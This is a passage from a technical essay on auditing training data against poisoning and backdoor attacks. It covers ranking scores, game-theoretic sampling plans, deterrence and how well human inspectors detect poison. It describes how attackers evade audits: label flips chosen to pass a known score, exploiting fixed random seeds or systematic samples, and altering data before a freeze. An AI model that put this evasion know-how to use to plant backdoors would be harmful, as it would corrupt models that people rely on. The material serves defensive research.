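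How auditors divide the checks among classes can matter as much as the score. SPECTRE scores each class on its own scale. When Dey and Islam first ranked all the dog-attack records together and took the top 2,728, they found only 23.3% of the flips, because 2,372 of those records were outside the class that held almost all the flips. Checking the same number of records inside that class would have found 80.5%. An auditor does not normally know which class to check, but a few flips found early in a random sample could suggest one.

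A smaller problem is ties, which are common when a score has few possible values. The neighbour test's score is a count out of 20 neighbours, so it can take only 21 values. In the truck attack, 396 records shared the highest score, and Dey and Islam's ranking left tied records in file order. An auditor with 200 checks would therefore inspect the first 200 of them in the file, which is a poor choice if an attacker can influence the order. Choosing among tied records at random avoids this and needs no extra checks.

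### Poison among the records that look cleanest

Zeng and colleagues studied the opposite end of the ranking. Many defences need a small set of clean records, so the team tested whether a score could pick 1,000 clean records from a poisoned dataset. They took the 100 records that looked least suspicious from each class of CIFAR-10 and compared the share of poison in that selection with the share in a random one.

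Self-influence did worse than random selection for seven of the 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. In the clearest case, an attacker labelled 1,000 cats as dogs, so one in six "dog" labels was wrong. Of the 100 "dogs" that looked least suspicious by self-influence, 28 were cats, compared with about 17 in a random selection. Self-influence also did worse than chance for seven of 11 attacks on a dataset of traffic signs and four of nine on one of faces. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. For one of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, the selection contained 1.08 times as much poison as a random one, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between runs. For another attack, the selection contained none.

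An auditor normally checks the most suspicious records, so these results do not measure how much poison the auditor would find. A score can rank some poisoned records at the bottom of the list and many others near the top. But the 28 cats labeled as dogs would be among the last records with that label to be checked, so auditors should not treat a low self-influence score as evidence that a record is safe.

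Ranking records by their loss after two rounds of training worked well on natural errors, but it can also fail on poisoned records. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the poisoned records of most backdoor attacks had a lower loss than clean ones early in training, presumably because the trigger is easy to learn. An auditor who starts with the highest early losses would reach those records last. Reversing the order does not solve the problem, because the right order depends on the attack, which the auditor does not know. When Zeng and colleagues treated a low early loss as suspicious in a dataset with randomly flipped labels, about nine tenths of the records selected as clean had wrong labels.

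### Detection scores and safer models

Researchers usually use AUROC to choose between rankings. AUROC gives every part of the list the same weight, but a limited audit reaches only the top. Suppose two of five records have flipped labels. If the flips rank first and fourth, the flipped record ranks above the correct one in four of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.67. AUROC is also 0.67 if the flips rank second and third. But an auditor who can check only one record finds a flip only with the first ranking.

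AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is closer to what an auditor needs. To compute it, we note the share of checks so far that have found a flip each time the auditor reaches one, and average those shares. In the five-record example, flips in first and fourth place give (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75, and flips in second and third give (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. Ordering the attacked CIFAR-10 data at random would give about 0.03.

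Dey and Islam used both measures to compare several scores on the public encoder's features. For each score, they deleted the same number of top-ranked records (2,728 in the dog attack) and retrained the model. Confident Learning is a widely used method for finding label errors.

| Score, dogs labelled "cat" | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
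| Neighbour test, finer scale | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Prototype score | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Prototype score, trimmed averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

("Trimmed" means that the class averages leave out the fifth of each class that lies furthest from its centre, where flipped images tend to be. This is the version in the table of human checks.)

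Someone who chose by AUROC would pick the finer neighbour test and get more than twice the attack success rate left by the prototype scores. Confident Learning also has a higher AUROC than both prototype scores, but it produces the worst model. AUPRC is a better guide here because it separates the prototype scores from the rest.

Dey and Islam also stress cases in which the score with the higher AUPRC gave the worse model, including the finer neighbour test and trimming the averages. These differences may well be noise, because they are only about three percentage points and the trimmed prototype audit's result had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three training runs.

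The results for trucks labelled "deer" are harder to dismiss. The neighbour test and Confident Learning had similar AUPRCs, 0.614 and 0.584, and Dey and Islam deleted 2,981 records with each. After retraining, the attack success rate was 8.6% with the neighbour test and 51.3% with Confident Learning. The number of flips each method missed probably explains much of this gap. The neighbour test found 91.3% of the flips and left about 130. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, 150 flips gave an attack success rate of 12.4% and 300 gave 54.9%, so missing another 150 or so would account for the difference. When between 150 and 300 flips remain, a small difference in how many an audit finds can decide whether the backdoor survives.

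Elsewhere on that curve, finding more poison hardly matters. Cutting the flips from 1,500 to 1,000 lowers the attack success rate by less than half a percentage point, so an audit that finds a third of the poison may achieve almost nothing. At the other end, removing the last few flips brings little benefit because they do little harm. An auditor who does not know the shape of the curve for the attack in question cannot infer a level of safety from a detection score.

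Deletion using the trimmed prototype score stopped the truck attack. Over three training runs, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 89.5% to 92.2%, close to the 92.6% of a model trained on correct labels. In the dog attack, the success rate fell from 94.7% to 24.3%. Finding 90% of that attack's flipped labels takes 3,432 deletions, so the 2,728 that Dey and Islam made must have left more than 150 flipped labels in place.

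### When the attacker knows the score

In all the experiments above, FLIP chose its flips without regard to any audit. Dey and Islam's defence-aware attacker used only flips that would score below a cutoff. In the dog attack, the prototype score found 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it, the same share that about 700 uniformly random checks would find on average. The neighbour test, which had done much worse against the original attack, found 58.5% of the same flips.

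That comparison favours the neighbour test, because the attacker was evading the other score. But the neighbour test also seems inherently harder to evade. At equally strict cutoffs, the attacker could find 579 flips that stayed below the prototype cutoff but only five that stayed below the neighbour one. Dey and Islam attribute this to the neighbour test's coarse scale, which gives an attacker little guidance on how to lower a record's score. It probably also matters that the tests measure different things. A dog labelled "cat" can pass the prototype test if it resembles the average cat about as much as the average dog. It can pass the neighbour test only if it is surrounded by real cats or other images labelled "cat", which few dogs are.

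Every score measures some feature that poisoned records tend to have, such as a label that disagrees with similar images. An attacker who knows the score can avoid that feature if the attack works without it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that attacks designed around common filters could get past them. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which defenders treat a new feature as evidence of poisoning and attackers then learn to suppress it. It proposes looking for features that an attack cannot lose without losing most of its effect.

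An auditor could keep the score secret or use one the attacker doesn't expect. Dey and Islam tested the second idea by deleting the top 5% of the data under each combination of attacker and auditor. They trained each model three times.

| Score the attacker evades | Score the auditor uses | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Neighbour | 13.8% |
| Neighbour | Prototype | 15.8% |
| Prototype | Prototype | 24.2% |
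| Prototype | Neighbour | 22.2% |

Switching did not clearly help against either attacker. It made the result slightly worse against the attacker who evaded the neighbour test, although the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.046 from three runs). Against the attacker who evaded the prototype score, switching found more of the flips without detectably improving the model. Dey and Islam call this saturation, meaning that past some point, removing more poison no longer makes the model safer.

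However, the evasive attacks were already weak before any deletion. Deletion lowered their success rate by only four to five percentage points, so without it they must have succeeded less than 30% of the time. The original attack on dogs succeeded 94.7% of the time, and a model trained on correct labels makes the same mistake on 6.1% of triggered dogs. The attacker had lost most of the backdoor's effect by using only inconspicuous flips. A score that the attacker knows can therefore still protect the model by forcing the attacker to use weaker poison, even when the auditors find hardly any of it.

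The extent of this protection is uncertain, because the attacker in these experiments could not choose the new labels and did not rerun FLIP's optimisation with the cutoff built in. Rerunning it might have produced flips that were both inconspicuous and effective.

Zeng and colleagues report one case in which knowing how records are scored did not help an attacker. Their method, META-SIFT, picks clean records by splitting the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. They tried two ways of disguising poisoned images to evade it, and both times it still selected 1,000 records without any poison. This was a fair test for one backdoor, because the disguised attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. For another, the disguise had cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 10%, so its exclusion is only weak evidence that the method can withstand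 disguised attacks.

META-SIFT resisted the disguised records partly because it trains new models on the dataset as received. The records fooled the models that the attacker had optimised against, but not the ones trained afterwards. META-SIFT's task is also easier than an auditor's because it only has to select a small set of the cleanest records. A poisoned record has to look cleaner than nearly everything else in its class to get into that set, whereas it can avoid a human check by looking less suspicious than the few thousand records at the top of the auditor's list. META-SIFT failed when half of the records under attack were poisoned, because it assumes that most records are clean.

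### Counting the inconspicuous flips

Whether an attacker can evade a label audit depends on the classes, because some dogs look like cats but no truck in CIFAR-10 looks like a deer. To measure this for a pair such as dogs and cats, Dey and Islam counted every dog in the training set that would score 0.5 or less on the neighbour test if somebody relabelled it "cat". A score of 0.5 or less means that at least half of the dog's neighbours already carry the label "cat". The calculation needs the encoder and the correct labels, but no attack or training run.

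The table compares this count with the results of the original FLIP attack, which was not designed to evade the audit. The audit used the trimmed prototype score.

| Attack | Inconspicuous flips available | AUPRC | Attack success, no audit | Attack success after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
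| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The audit removed the backdoor where the count was zero, but left about a quarter of triggered images misclassified where it was higher. Among counts above zero, the size made no visible difference to the retrained model, although detection became steadily worse as the count rose. Dey and Islam therefore treat the count as a yes-or-no indicator. The evidence for even this use is thin, because they trained models for only one of the 29 pairs, out of 90 possible, that have a count of zero.

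The count also affects what an attacker who knows the audit can do. For trucks and deer, requiring flips to score at most 0.9 on the neighbour test, a very lenient cutoff, reduced the attack success rate from 99.9% to 1.7%. Only eight trucks qualified. This attack therefore needs suspicious labels, and *TraceGuard* recommends looking for features that an attack needs. In the dog attack, success fell gradually as the cutoff became stricter, because 1,164 dogs qualified at 0.9 and 265 still did at 0.5.

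Only four of the 90 pairs have a count above 43, so an attacker trying to evade the ranking has fairly few good options in CIFAR-10. Datasets with many closely related classes, such as dog breeds or kinds of tree, would probably offer more. The count may also understate how much an attacker could hide, because flipped images that lie close together become one another's neighbours and lower one another's scores.

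Calculating the count requires correct labels, so auditors cannot do it for a dataset they distrust. They might estimate it from an older, trusted dataset with the same classes, or from the suspect labels themselves, though Dey and Islam did not test whether the suspect labels would give a useful estimate. Where the count is high, a ranking is a weak defence against someone who knows it, and auditors have reason to choose some of their checks at random. If an attacker flipped the labels of exactly the 265 inconspicuous dogs, 500 uniformly random checks would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector would then have to recognise the animal as a dog, although it is surrounded by cats in the feature space.

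## Dividing the budget against an attacker who knows the plan

An attacker who knows how auditors rank records can keep poisoned ones out of the top few thousand places, and one who knows the sampling rule can favour records it seldom selects. Auditors can plan for this by treating the audit as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy before the other moves. The auditors first commit to a plan that gives each record an inclusion probability, which is its chance of being selected for checking. The attacker sees the plan and places the poisoned records. The auditors then draw a random sample according to the plan and check it. The minimax plan minimises the auditors' loss when the attacker makes the best possible response.

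### Equal harm, and one find is enough

Suppose that every poisoned record does the same harm, that inspectors recognise every poisoned record they check, and that one find is enough to expose the attack. Then uniform sampling is minimax among all plans for choosing n records, whether fixed or random.

1. Take any set of n records that the plan might select. The attacker has C(N, k) possible sets of k records to poison, and the selected records miss C(N − n, k) of them, namely those that lie entirely among the unchecked records.
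2. This number is the same for every set of n records. Averaged over all the attacker's options, the chance of escape is therefore C(N − n, k)/C(N, k) under every plan.
3. At least one option must do as well as the average, so under any plan the attacker can find k records that escape with at least this probability.
4. Under uniform sampling, all sets of k records have the same chance of escape, so that chance equals the average and the attacker cannot improve on it.

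With ten records, three checks and two poisoned records, every plan has a 53% chance of detection when averaged over the 45 possible poisoned pairs. A plan that always checks the same three records catches 24 of those pairs with certainty and never catches the other 21, so an attacker who knows the plan picks one of the 21. Uniform random sampling has a 53% chance of catching any given pair.

The auditors don't need to know k, because the argument works for every k. They also gain nothing by choosing each check based on earlier results, because every check before the first find comes back clean, and they can plan for that in advance.

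A plan can give every record the same inclusion probability and still be vulnerable to an attacker who knows it. Suppose auditors with 100 checks take every 500th record in a file of 50,000, starting at a random record among the first 500. Each record has a 1 in 500 chance of being checked, the same as under uniform sampling. But an attacker who poisons 100 records spaced 500 apart has a 99.8% chance of escape, because the sample contains either all of them or none. Under uniform sampling, the chance would be 82%. Proportional stratification does not have this weakness, and its worst case is almost the same as that of uniform sampling.

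The proof also assumes that the attacker could have poisoned any record. If 40,000 of the 50,000 records came from a source that the attacker could not reach, the auditors can spread their checks over the other 10,000. If 50 records are poisoned, 2,000 checks would then have a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one, compared with 87% when they cover the whole file. But if the auditors are wrong about the source, they won't check any of the records that an attacker poisoned there.

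### Records that do unequal harm

Let w<sub>i</sub> be the harm that an error in record i would do if it reached the model. Suppose that the attacker places one error and that checking a record removes any error in it. An error in record i then does expected harm w<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>), where p<sub>i</sub> is the record's inclusion probability. The attacker chooses the record for which this is largest.

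To hold the attacker to some level v, the auditors need w<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) ≤ v for every record. A record that could do no more than v needs no checks, and any other record needs an inclusion probability of at least 1 − v/w<sub>i</sub>. The cheapest plan that achieves v is therefore

p<sub>i</sub> = max(0, 1 − v/w<sub>i</sub>).

Lowering v raises these probabilities, so the auditors can lower it only until the probabilities add up to n, the number of checks they have. If m records have a positive probability, then v = (m − n)/Σ(1/w<sub>i</sub>), where the sum runs over those m records.

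Suppose three records have harms of 10, 5 and 1, and the budget allows one check. If the first two records share the check, v = (2 − 1)/(1/10 + 1/5) = 3.3. The plan then checks the first record with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. The third needs no check, because an error there does a harm of 1, which is less than v. The table compares this plan with some obvious alternatives against attackers who place one or two errors.

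| Plan | Inclusion probabilities | Worst expected harm, one error | Worst expected harm, two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Always check the most harmful record | 1, 0, 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| In proportion to harm | 0.63, 0.31, 0.06 | 3.75 | 7.2 |
| Minimax for one error | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Minimax for two errors | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The auditors would gain nothing by hiding the one-error plan. An attacker who cannot see it can still guarantee an expected harm of at least 3.3 by choosing the first record a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time.

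Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, 2009) studied the same problem for police patrols and checkpoints, where attackers can exploit a predictable schedule. Their ORIGAMI algorithm equalises the attacker's options in this way. Addagada (*Governing the KV Cache*, 2026) applied the formula to customers who share a language-model server and might spy on one another. In a simulation with ten customers, the formula lowered the attacker's expected gain by 12.6% compared with random audits.

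The gain can be much larger when a few records could each do much more harm than the others. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 records have a harm of 10, the rest have a harm of 1, and the auditors have 1,000 checks. Uniform sampling leaves a worst expected harm of 9.8. The minimax plan lowers this to 0.99 by using about 450 checks on the 500 more harmful records and the remaining checks on the other records. Checking all 500 of the more harmful records and a uniform sample of 500 others works almost exactly as well and is easier to explain.

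To turn the probabilities into a list of records, auditors can use a simple method from *GUARD* (2025), a collection of test problems for this kind of game. They lay the records end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its inclusion probability, so the line has length n. They then pick a random point in the first unit of length, step along the line one unit at a time, and select every record they land on, including the one at the starting point. No record is longer than one unit, so none is selected twice. Auditors should shuffle the records first, or an attacker could exploit the regular steps, as in the every-500th-record example.

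*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) shows that when some inspectors can check only some records, the inclusion probabilities must meet extra limits. If only two inspectors read Swahili and they have time for 200 checks between them, the inclusion probabilities of the Swahili records can add up to no more than 200. Any set of probabilities that meets these limits and fits the budget can be turned into a draw.

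### Several errors

The best plan against one error may be a poor plan against two. In the table, it leaves an expected harm of 6.7 against two errors, which is worse than always checking the first record. An attacker with two errors will put one of them in the second record under almost any sensible plan. Extra checking there prevents half as much harm as it would on the first record, so the auditors should concentrate on the first until it is no more attractive to the attacker than the third, which happens at an inclusion probability of 0.9. *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games* (2020) finds more generally that both sides concentrate on the targets with the highest impact.

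The two-error column assumes that harms add up. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, show that under this assumption the expected result depends only on the chance that each target is attacked and the chance that it is defended, so it doesn't matter which records the auditors check together. They also cite proofs that games without this property are NP-hard to solve in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for large ones.

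The harm from a backdoor is not additive. In the FLIP experiments, a few hundred flipped labels caused most of the damage and further ones added almost nothing, so the harm from each flip depends on how many others survive the audit. Assuming additive harm may still be a fair approximation for attacks that only lower accuracy, but for a backdoor it would be better to ask whether the auditors can detect any attack large enough to work.

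Election auditors face almost the same question. In *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest consider an attacker who has altered electronic vote totals in some precincts, and auditors who recount the paper ballots in a sample of them. The attacker must shift a certain number of votes to change the winner, and can shift more in a large precinct than in a small one. Finding one altered precinct is enough to call for further investigation.

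One method in the same paper decides on each precinct independently. Translated to training data, it checks record i with probability

p<sub>i</sub> = 1 − e<sup>−w<sub>i</sub>/c</sup>,

so an error there escapes with probability e<sup>−w<sub>i</sub>/c</sup>. The probability that every error escapes is the product of these terms, which is e<sup>−W/c</sup>, where W is the total harm of the poisoned records. The attacker's chance of escape therefore depends only on the total, and not on whether it comes from a few harmful records or many mild ones. If an attack needs a total of at least C to succeed, setting c = C/3 gives a 95% chance of detecting it.

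Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 records have a harm of 10 and the others have a harm of 1, and that a working attack needs a total of 500. The attacker could use 50 harmful records, 500 mild ones or a mixture. The rule checks each harmful record with probability 5.8% and each mild one with probability 0.6%, so it checks about 350 records on average. Uniform sampling would need about 2,900 checks to have the same chance of catching an attack that uses 50 harmful records. Aslam and colleagues found a smaller reduction on data from real elections, where their methods cut the number of votes counted by a factor of two or three. They could compute the exact optimal plan only for elections with fewer than a dozen precincts.

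When every p<sub>i</sub> is small, this rule is nearly the same as checking in proportion to harm, so proportional checking is close to right against an attacker who needs many records. The one-error example shows that it is not right in general. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) gives another counterexample in a game where a developer shifts a model's failures to wherever an auditor measures least precisely.

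### What a ranking costs, and what it may win

Auditors who use a ranking for part of the budget give up some of the guarantee that uniform sampling provides. Suppose they can check 2,000 of 50,000 records, of which 50 are poisoned. If they choose all 2,000 uniformly at random, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one poisoned record. If they instead spend 1,000 checks on the top-ranked records and the attacker keeps all the poisoned records out of that group, only the other 1,000 checks can find any, and the chance falls to 64%.

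The last column of the table shows the minimum chance of the ranking catching at least one poisoned record that the mixed plan needs to detect the attack as often as uniform sampling does.

| Checks given to the ranking | Uniform checks | Guaranteed detection probability | Break-even chance that the ranking catches something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 87% | – |
| 500 | 1,500 | 78% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 64% | 64% |
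| 1,500 | 500 | 40% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 87% |

Moving the first 500 checks from uniform sampling to a ranking lowers the chance of detection by about nine percentage points, and moving the last 500 lowers it by 40. An auditor can therefore give a ranking a small share of the budget with fairly little loss, but abandoning uniform sampling makes the audit much weaker.

If auditors only want to detect poison, half of the budget is a lot to give to a ranking that has to succeed 64% of the time. The case for a ranking is stronger if they want to remove the poison, because the best ranking of the truck-to-deer data found about thirty times as many flips as uniform sampling would have with the same number of checks. Auditors who think an attacker probably did not know their score may reasonably accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for finding more of the poison.

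A ranking can also help against an attacker who knows it, if evading it requires more poisoned records. Dey and Islam's defence-aware attacker lost most of the backdoor's effect by using only inconspicuous flips. If such an attacker could make up for the weaker records by using more of them, the uniform checks would be more likely to find one. In the example, the mixed plan matches the original 87% chance of detection once avoiding the top 1,000 places requires 99 poisoned records instead of 50. So giving half of the checks to a ranking doesn't reduce the chance of detection if evading that ranking about doubles the number of records an attack needs. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for a real attack, but it would be more useful to know than the ranking's AUROC.

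Auditors can also make the ranked part less predictable by drawing its 1,000 checks at random from the 5,000 most suspicious records. A poisoned record just outside the top 1,000 would then have a one in five chance of being checked. If the attacker has not tried to evade the ranking, this would find less poison than checking the top 1,000.

Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested random cutoffs for an automatic filter that deletes the records furthest from the centre of the data. If the cutoff is fixed, the attacker does best by putting the poison just inside it. They argue that no fixed cutoff is likely to be stable, because each side would want to change its choice after seeing the other's. They trained a spam classifier on 3,220 emails and let the attacker control 20% of the training data. Choosing at random between removing 5.8% and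 15.7% of the data gave an accuracy of 85.6%, and choosing among three cutoffs gave 86.1%. Both were higher than the accuracy with any fixed cutoff.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. There were only 1,381 test emails, so the half-point difference between the two mixtures could easily be chance. The experiment also measured ordinary accuracy rather than the success of a backdoor. Finally, a strict cutoff makes a deleting filter discard good records, whereas the drawback of human checks is the time they take.

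### Deterrence

The analysis so far has assumed that the attacker has nothing to lose. Many real inspections work because people who expect to be caught decide not to cheat, and a separate body of theory covers such inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who has limited resources and must judge data that the inspected party may have manipulated. It traces the field from its start in arms control in the 1960s to later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

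An inspector in these games can gain by announcing the procedure. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspectors who announce their procedure and whose tests sometimes raise false alarms. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party then follows the rules. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, considers an inspector who must spread a few inspections over a longer period. The best random schedule is the same whether or not the inspector announces it, but the announcement makes the inspected party, which would otherwise sometimes cheat, act legally as long as any inspections remain.

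Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, bring this closer to a data audit by adding a punishment to the game of inclusion probabilities. Their example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without a good reason. If an attacker gains w from an unchecked violation and pays a fine F for a checked one, the expected gain is (1 − p)w − pF. It is zero or less when

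p ≥ w/(w + F).

If the attacker's gain equals the harm and the fine is 10, the three records from the earlier example, with harms of 10, 5 and 1, must be checked with probabilities of at least 0.50, 0.33 and 0.09 to make every attack unprofitable. These add up to 0.92, so one check is enough. Without a fine, the best plan left an expected harm of 3.3. Large fines also have a drawback, because people work badly when they are afraid. Blocki and colleagues let the auditor choose the fine and the inspection plan together.

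Punishment could make a large difference for paid annotators. Suppose someone offers a worker $50 to flip 20 labels, and the worker would lose $500 of future income if caught. Refusing is the better choice if the chance of being caught is at least 50/550, or 9%. Checking about one in 200 of the worker's labels is enough for that, while a 95% chance of finding one of the 20 flips would mean checking about one in seven. (This assumes that the worker doesn't get the $50 if the flips come to light, and that inspectors can tell a bribed flip from a slip.)

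The second assumption is more doubtful. If honest workers mislabel 3% of records and the firm dismisses anyone with at least one wrong label in 20 checked records, it will dismiss 46% of its honest workers. A stricter standard of proof would avoid this but need more checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies using audits to discourage people from gaming automated decisions, also finds that false positives and the cost of auditing reduce the benefit.

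In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, people respond to the inspection rate they expect, which may be lower than the true rate if the audit is hidden. A firm that wants to deter its annotators may therefore do best to tell them how often it checks.

Deterrence probably adds very little for data from the open web. The owner of an expired domain may be anonymous and loses almost nothing if a dataset's maintainers delete a few images. Even a paid annotator who is caught may be able to open a new account. Blocki and colleagues also assume that someone outside the organisation, such as a journalist or a government, eventually discovers the violations that the audit missed, but a backdoor may stay hidden until the attacker uses it, and possibly after that.

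### From patrols to feedback data

Kim and colleagues propose applying these games to the human feedback that developers use to train language models. The attacker chooses which feedback to corrupt so that the model departs as far as possible from its intended behaviour, and the developer commits to a plan for rechecking feedback. Under this plan, the developer might compare annotators with one another or inspect the most influential records more often. Kim and colleagues support the approach by citing its use in scheduling US air marshals, Coast Guard patrols and checkpoints at Los Angeles airport.

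The proposal includes no experiment on feedback data, and success at airports is limited evidence that it would work there. An airport has relatively few terminals and checkpoints, and its security staff know roughly how bad an attack on each would be. A feedback dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of records whose harms nobody has measured. Kim and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with annotators who collude and datasets that change over time.

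If the auditors misestimate the harms, a minimax plan can do worse than uniform sampling. Suppose the third record in the example can do a harm of 8, but the auditors think it can do only 1. The one-error plan never checks that record, so an attacker who chooses it is certain to do a harm of 8. Uniform sampling would have limited the expected harm to 6.7. It is safer to use an upper limit for each harm than a best guess. With a limit of 8 for the third record, the auditors would check the three records with probabilities 0.53, 0.06 and 0.41, which limits the expected harm to 4.7. The original plan would have limited it to 3.3 if the third record's harm had really been 1.

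Influence scores are a natural way to estimate harms, but an attacker can affect the scores. In the parcel example, adding a second copy of the wrong record made both copies look less unusual. An attacker who knows the minimax plan can aim to keep a poisoned record's estimated harm below v, because records below v receive no checks. Influence scores also measure the effect of a record as it stands in one training run, while the plan requires the most harm an attacker could do with that record.

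Election auditors avoid the problem by basing their limits on something the attacker can hardly change. Aslam and colleagues assume that an attacker would not dare to switch more than about 20% of a precinct's votes, so the limit depends only on the precinct's size. For training data, the limit might depend on the number of records from each website or annotator. A supplier of 10,000 records can do more damage than a supplier of ten, whatever the records' influence scores. But an attacker who opens a thousand accounts can look like a thousand small suppliers, so these limits are only as reliable as the firm's knowledge of who its suppliers are.

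All of these plans also assume that inspectors recognise every error in the records they check. If they recognise an error in record i with probability s<sub>i</sub>, the expected harm becomes w<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>). If inspectors would miss half of the errors in the first of the three records, the expected harm there is 5 even when they always check it, so no plan can hold the attacker below that level. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) proves several results about the best audit policies but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open question.

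### Drawing the sample last

The guarantees in this section hold only if the attacker cannot know which records the auditors will check. For the same reason, election officials choose which precincts to audit by dice or another random method after the votes have been counted electronically. Aslam and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the method and each precinct's probability of being chosen, since the law may prescribe both, but does not know how the dice will land.

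An audit of training data can follow the same order. The auditors first settle the rule, which they may publish. They then freeze the dataset by storing a copy and recording a cryptographic fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character. They draw the sample only after the dataset is frozen. If they draw it earlier, anyone who sees the list of sampled records can leave those clean and poison others, and the probability of detection falls to zero.

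A partial leak lowers the chance of detection but doesn't eliminate it. If an attacker learns half of a uniform sample of 2,000 records before the freeze, only the other 1,000 checks can find poisoned records. The detection probability for 50 poisoned records is then 64%, the same as if the auditors had used the leaked 1,000 checks on a ranking that the attacker evaded.

An attacker can learn which examples will be checked without seeing a list of them. Programs usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Programmers often write a fixed seed into a script so that others can reproduce their results. An attacker who has the script and knows the size and order of the final file can work out the sample in advance. To keep the draw reproducible without this risk, auditors can roll dice in front of witnesses after the freeze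 and use the result as the seed. This also prevents the auditors from redrawing until they get a sample they like.

Freezing the data is just as important after the draw, because the owner of a web address can change the picture there at any time. If auditors look at the pictures on Monday and the developer downloads them on Friday, the model may learn from pictures that nobody checked. The auditors have to check the stored copy that the developer will use for training. Records added later need their own draw, because a sample of the old file cannot include them.

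Auditors also need to draw a new random sample if they audit the same dataset again after suppliers have been able to change it. Otherwise, an attacker who knows which records the first audit covered could avoid those records and poison others. Blocki and colleagues compare a good audit to a good cipher, which should remain secure even when everyone knows how it works. The random sample corresponds to the cipher's key, but it has to stay secret only until nobody can change the data.

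## What a human inspector can and cannot see

Sampling a poisoned record helps an audit only if the inspector notices the poisoning. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that inspectors catch every poisoned record they check. In practice, they miss a few records with some kinds of poisoning and nearly all records with others, depending mainly on which part of the record the attacker changed.

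### Forty-eight labellers and sixteen attacks

Zeng and colleagues tested how well people spot poisoned pictures, with 48 labellers from three professional data-labelling companies. They built 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and poisoned the same 100 pictures in each, using a different attack for each dataset. Reusing the same pictures meant that no attack looked easier to spot just because it had been applied to clearer photographs. Three labellers inspected each dataset, and nobody inspected more than one. The labellers saw each picture with its label and decided whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

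| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned pictures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 91.7% |
| Picture and label | 10 | 89.2% |
| Picture only | 5 | under 14% |

The labellers also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures.

The first two rows are almost the same, although some of the ten attacks in the second row put a visible patch on the picture. This suggests that labellers detected the poison by its wrong label in both cases and that the triggers helped them little. When the label was right, they had to judge by the picture alone. In one of the picture-only attacks, no pixel changed by more than about 6% of the brightness scale. Zeng and colleagues note that flagging a tenth of the pictures at random would miss about 90% of the poison, which is hardly worse than the labellers did.

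The study covers one dataset of pictures only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues say the effects of resolution and subject matter need further study. An odd texture might be easier to see in a large photograph, but an attacker would also have more pixels to spread the change over.

The result for labels may be too optimistic, because the label-only attack gave each poisoned picture a random wrong class. Zeng and colleagues argue that a targeted attack would be no harder to spot for someone who judges one picture at a time, but I expect it would be harder in some cases. A random wrong label is often absurd, such as "ship" on a frog, whereas spotting any flip in the dog-to-cat attack requires the inspector to tell a dog from a cat in a thumbnail.

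### Sensitivity and false alarms

Let s be the inspectors' sensitivity, and suppose that it is the same for every poisoned record. Under uniform sampling, the auditors check and recognise a given poisoned record with probability s × n/N, so their chance of finding at least one of k is about

P ≈ 1 − (1 − sn/N)<sup>k</sup>.

If an inspector has sensitivity s, the probability of recognizing a poisoned record when checking it, then n checks by that inspector are worth sn checks by a perfect one. If 250 records are poisoned and the auditors check 1% of the dataset, a perfect inspector has a 92% chance of finding at least one. With the sensitivity that Zeng and colleagues measured for changed labels, 0.92, the chance is 90%. With a sensitivity of 0.14, roughly the best figure for changed pictures, it is 30%. To have a 95% chance, the auditors would have to check 1.3% of the dataset for changed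 labels and 8.5% for changed pictures.

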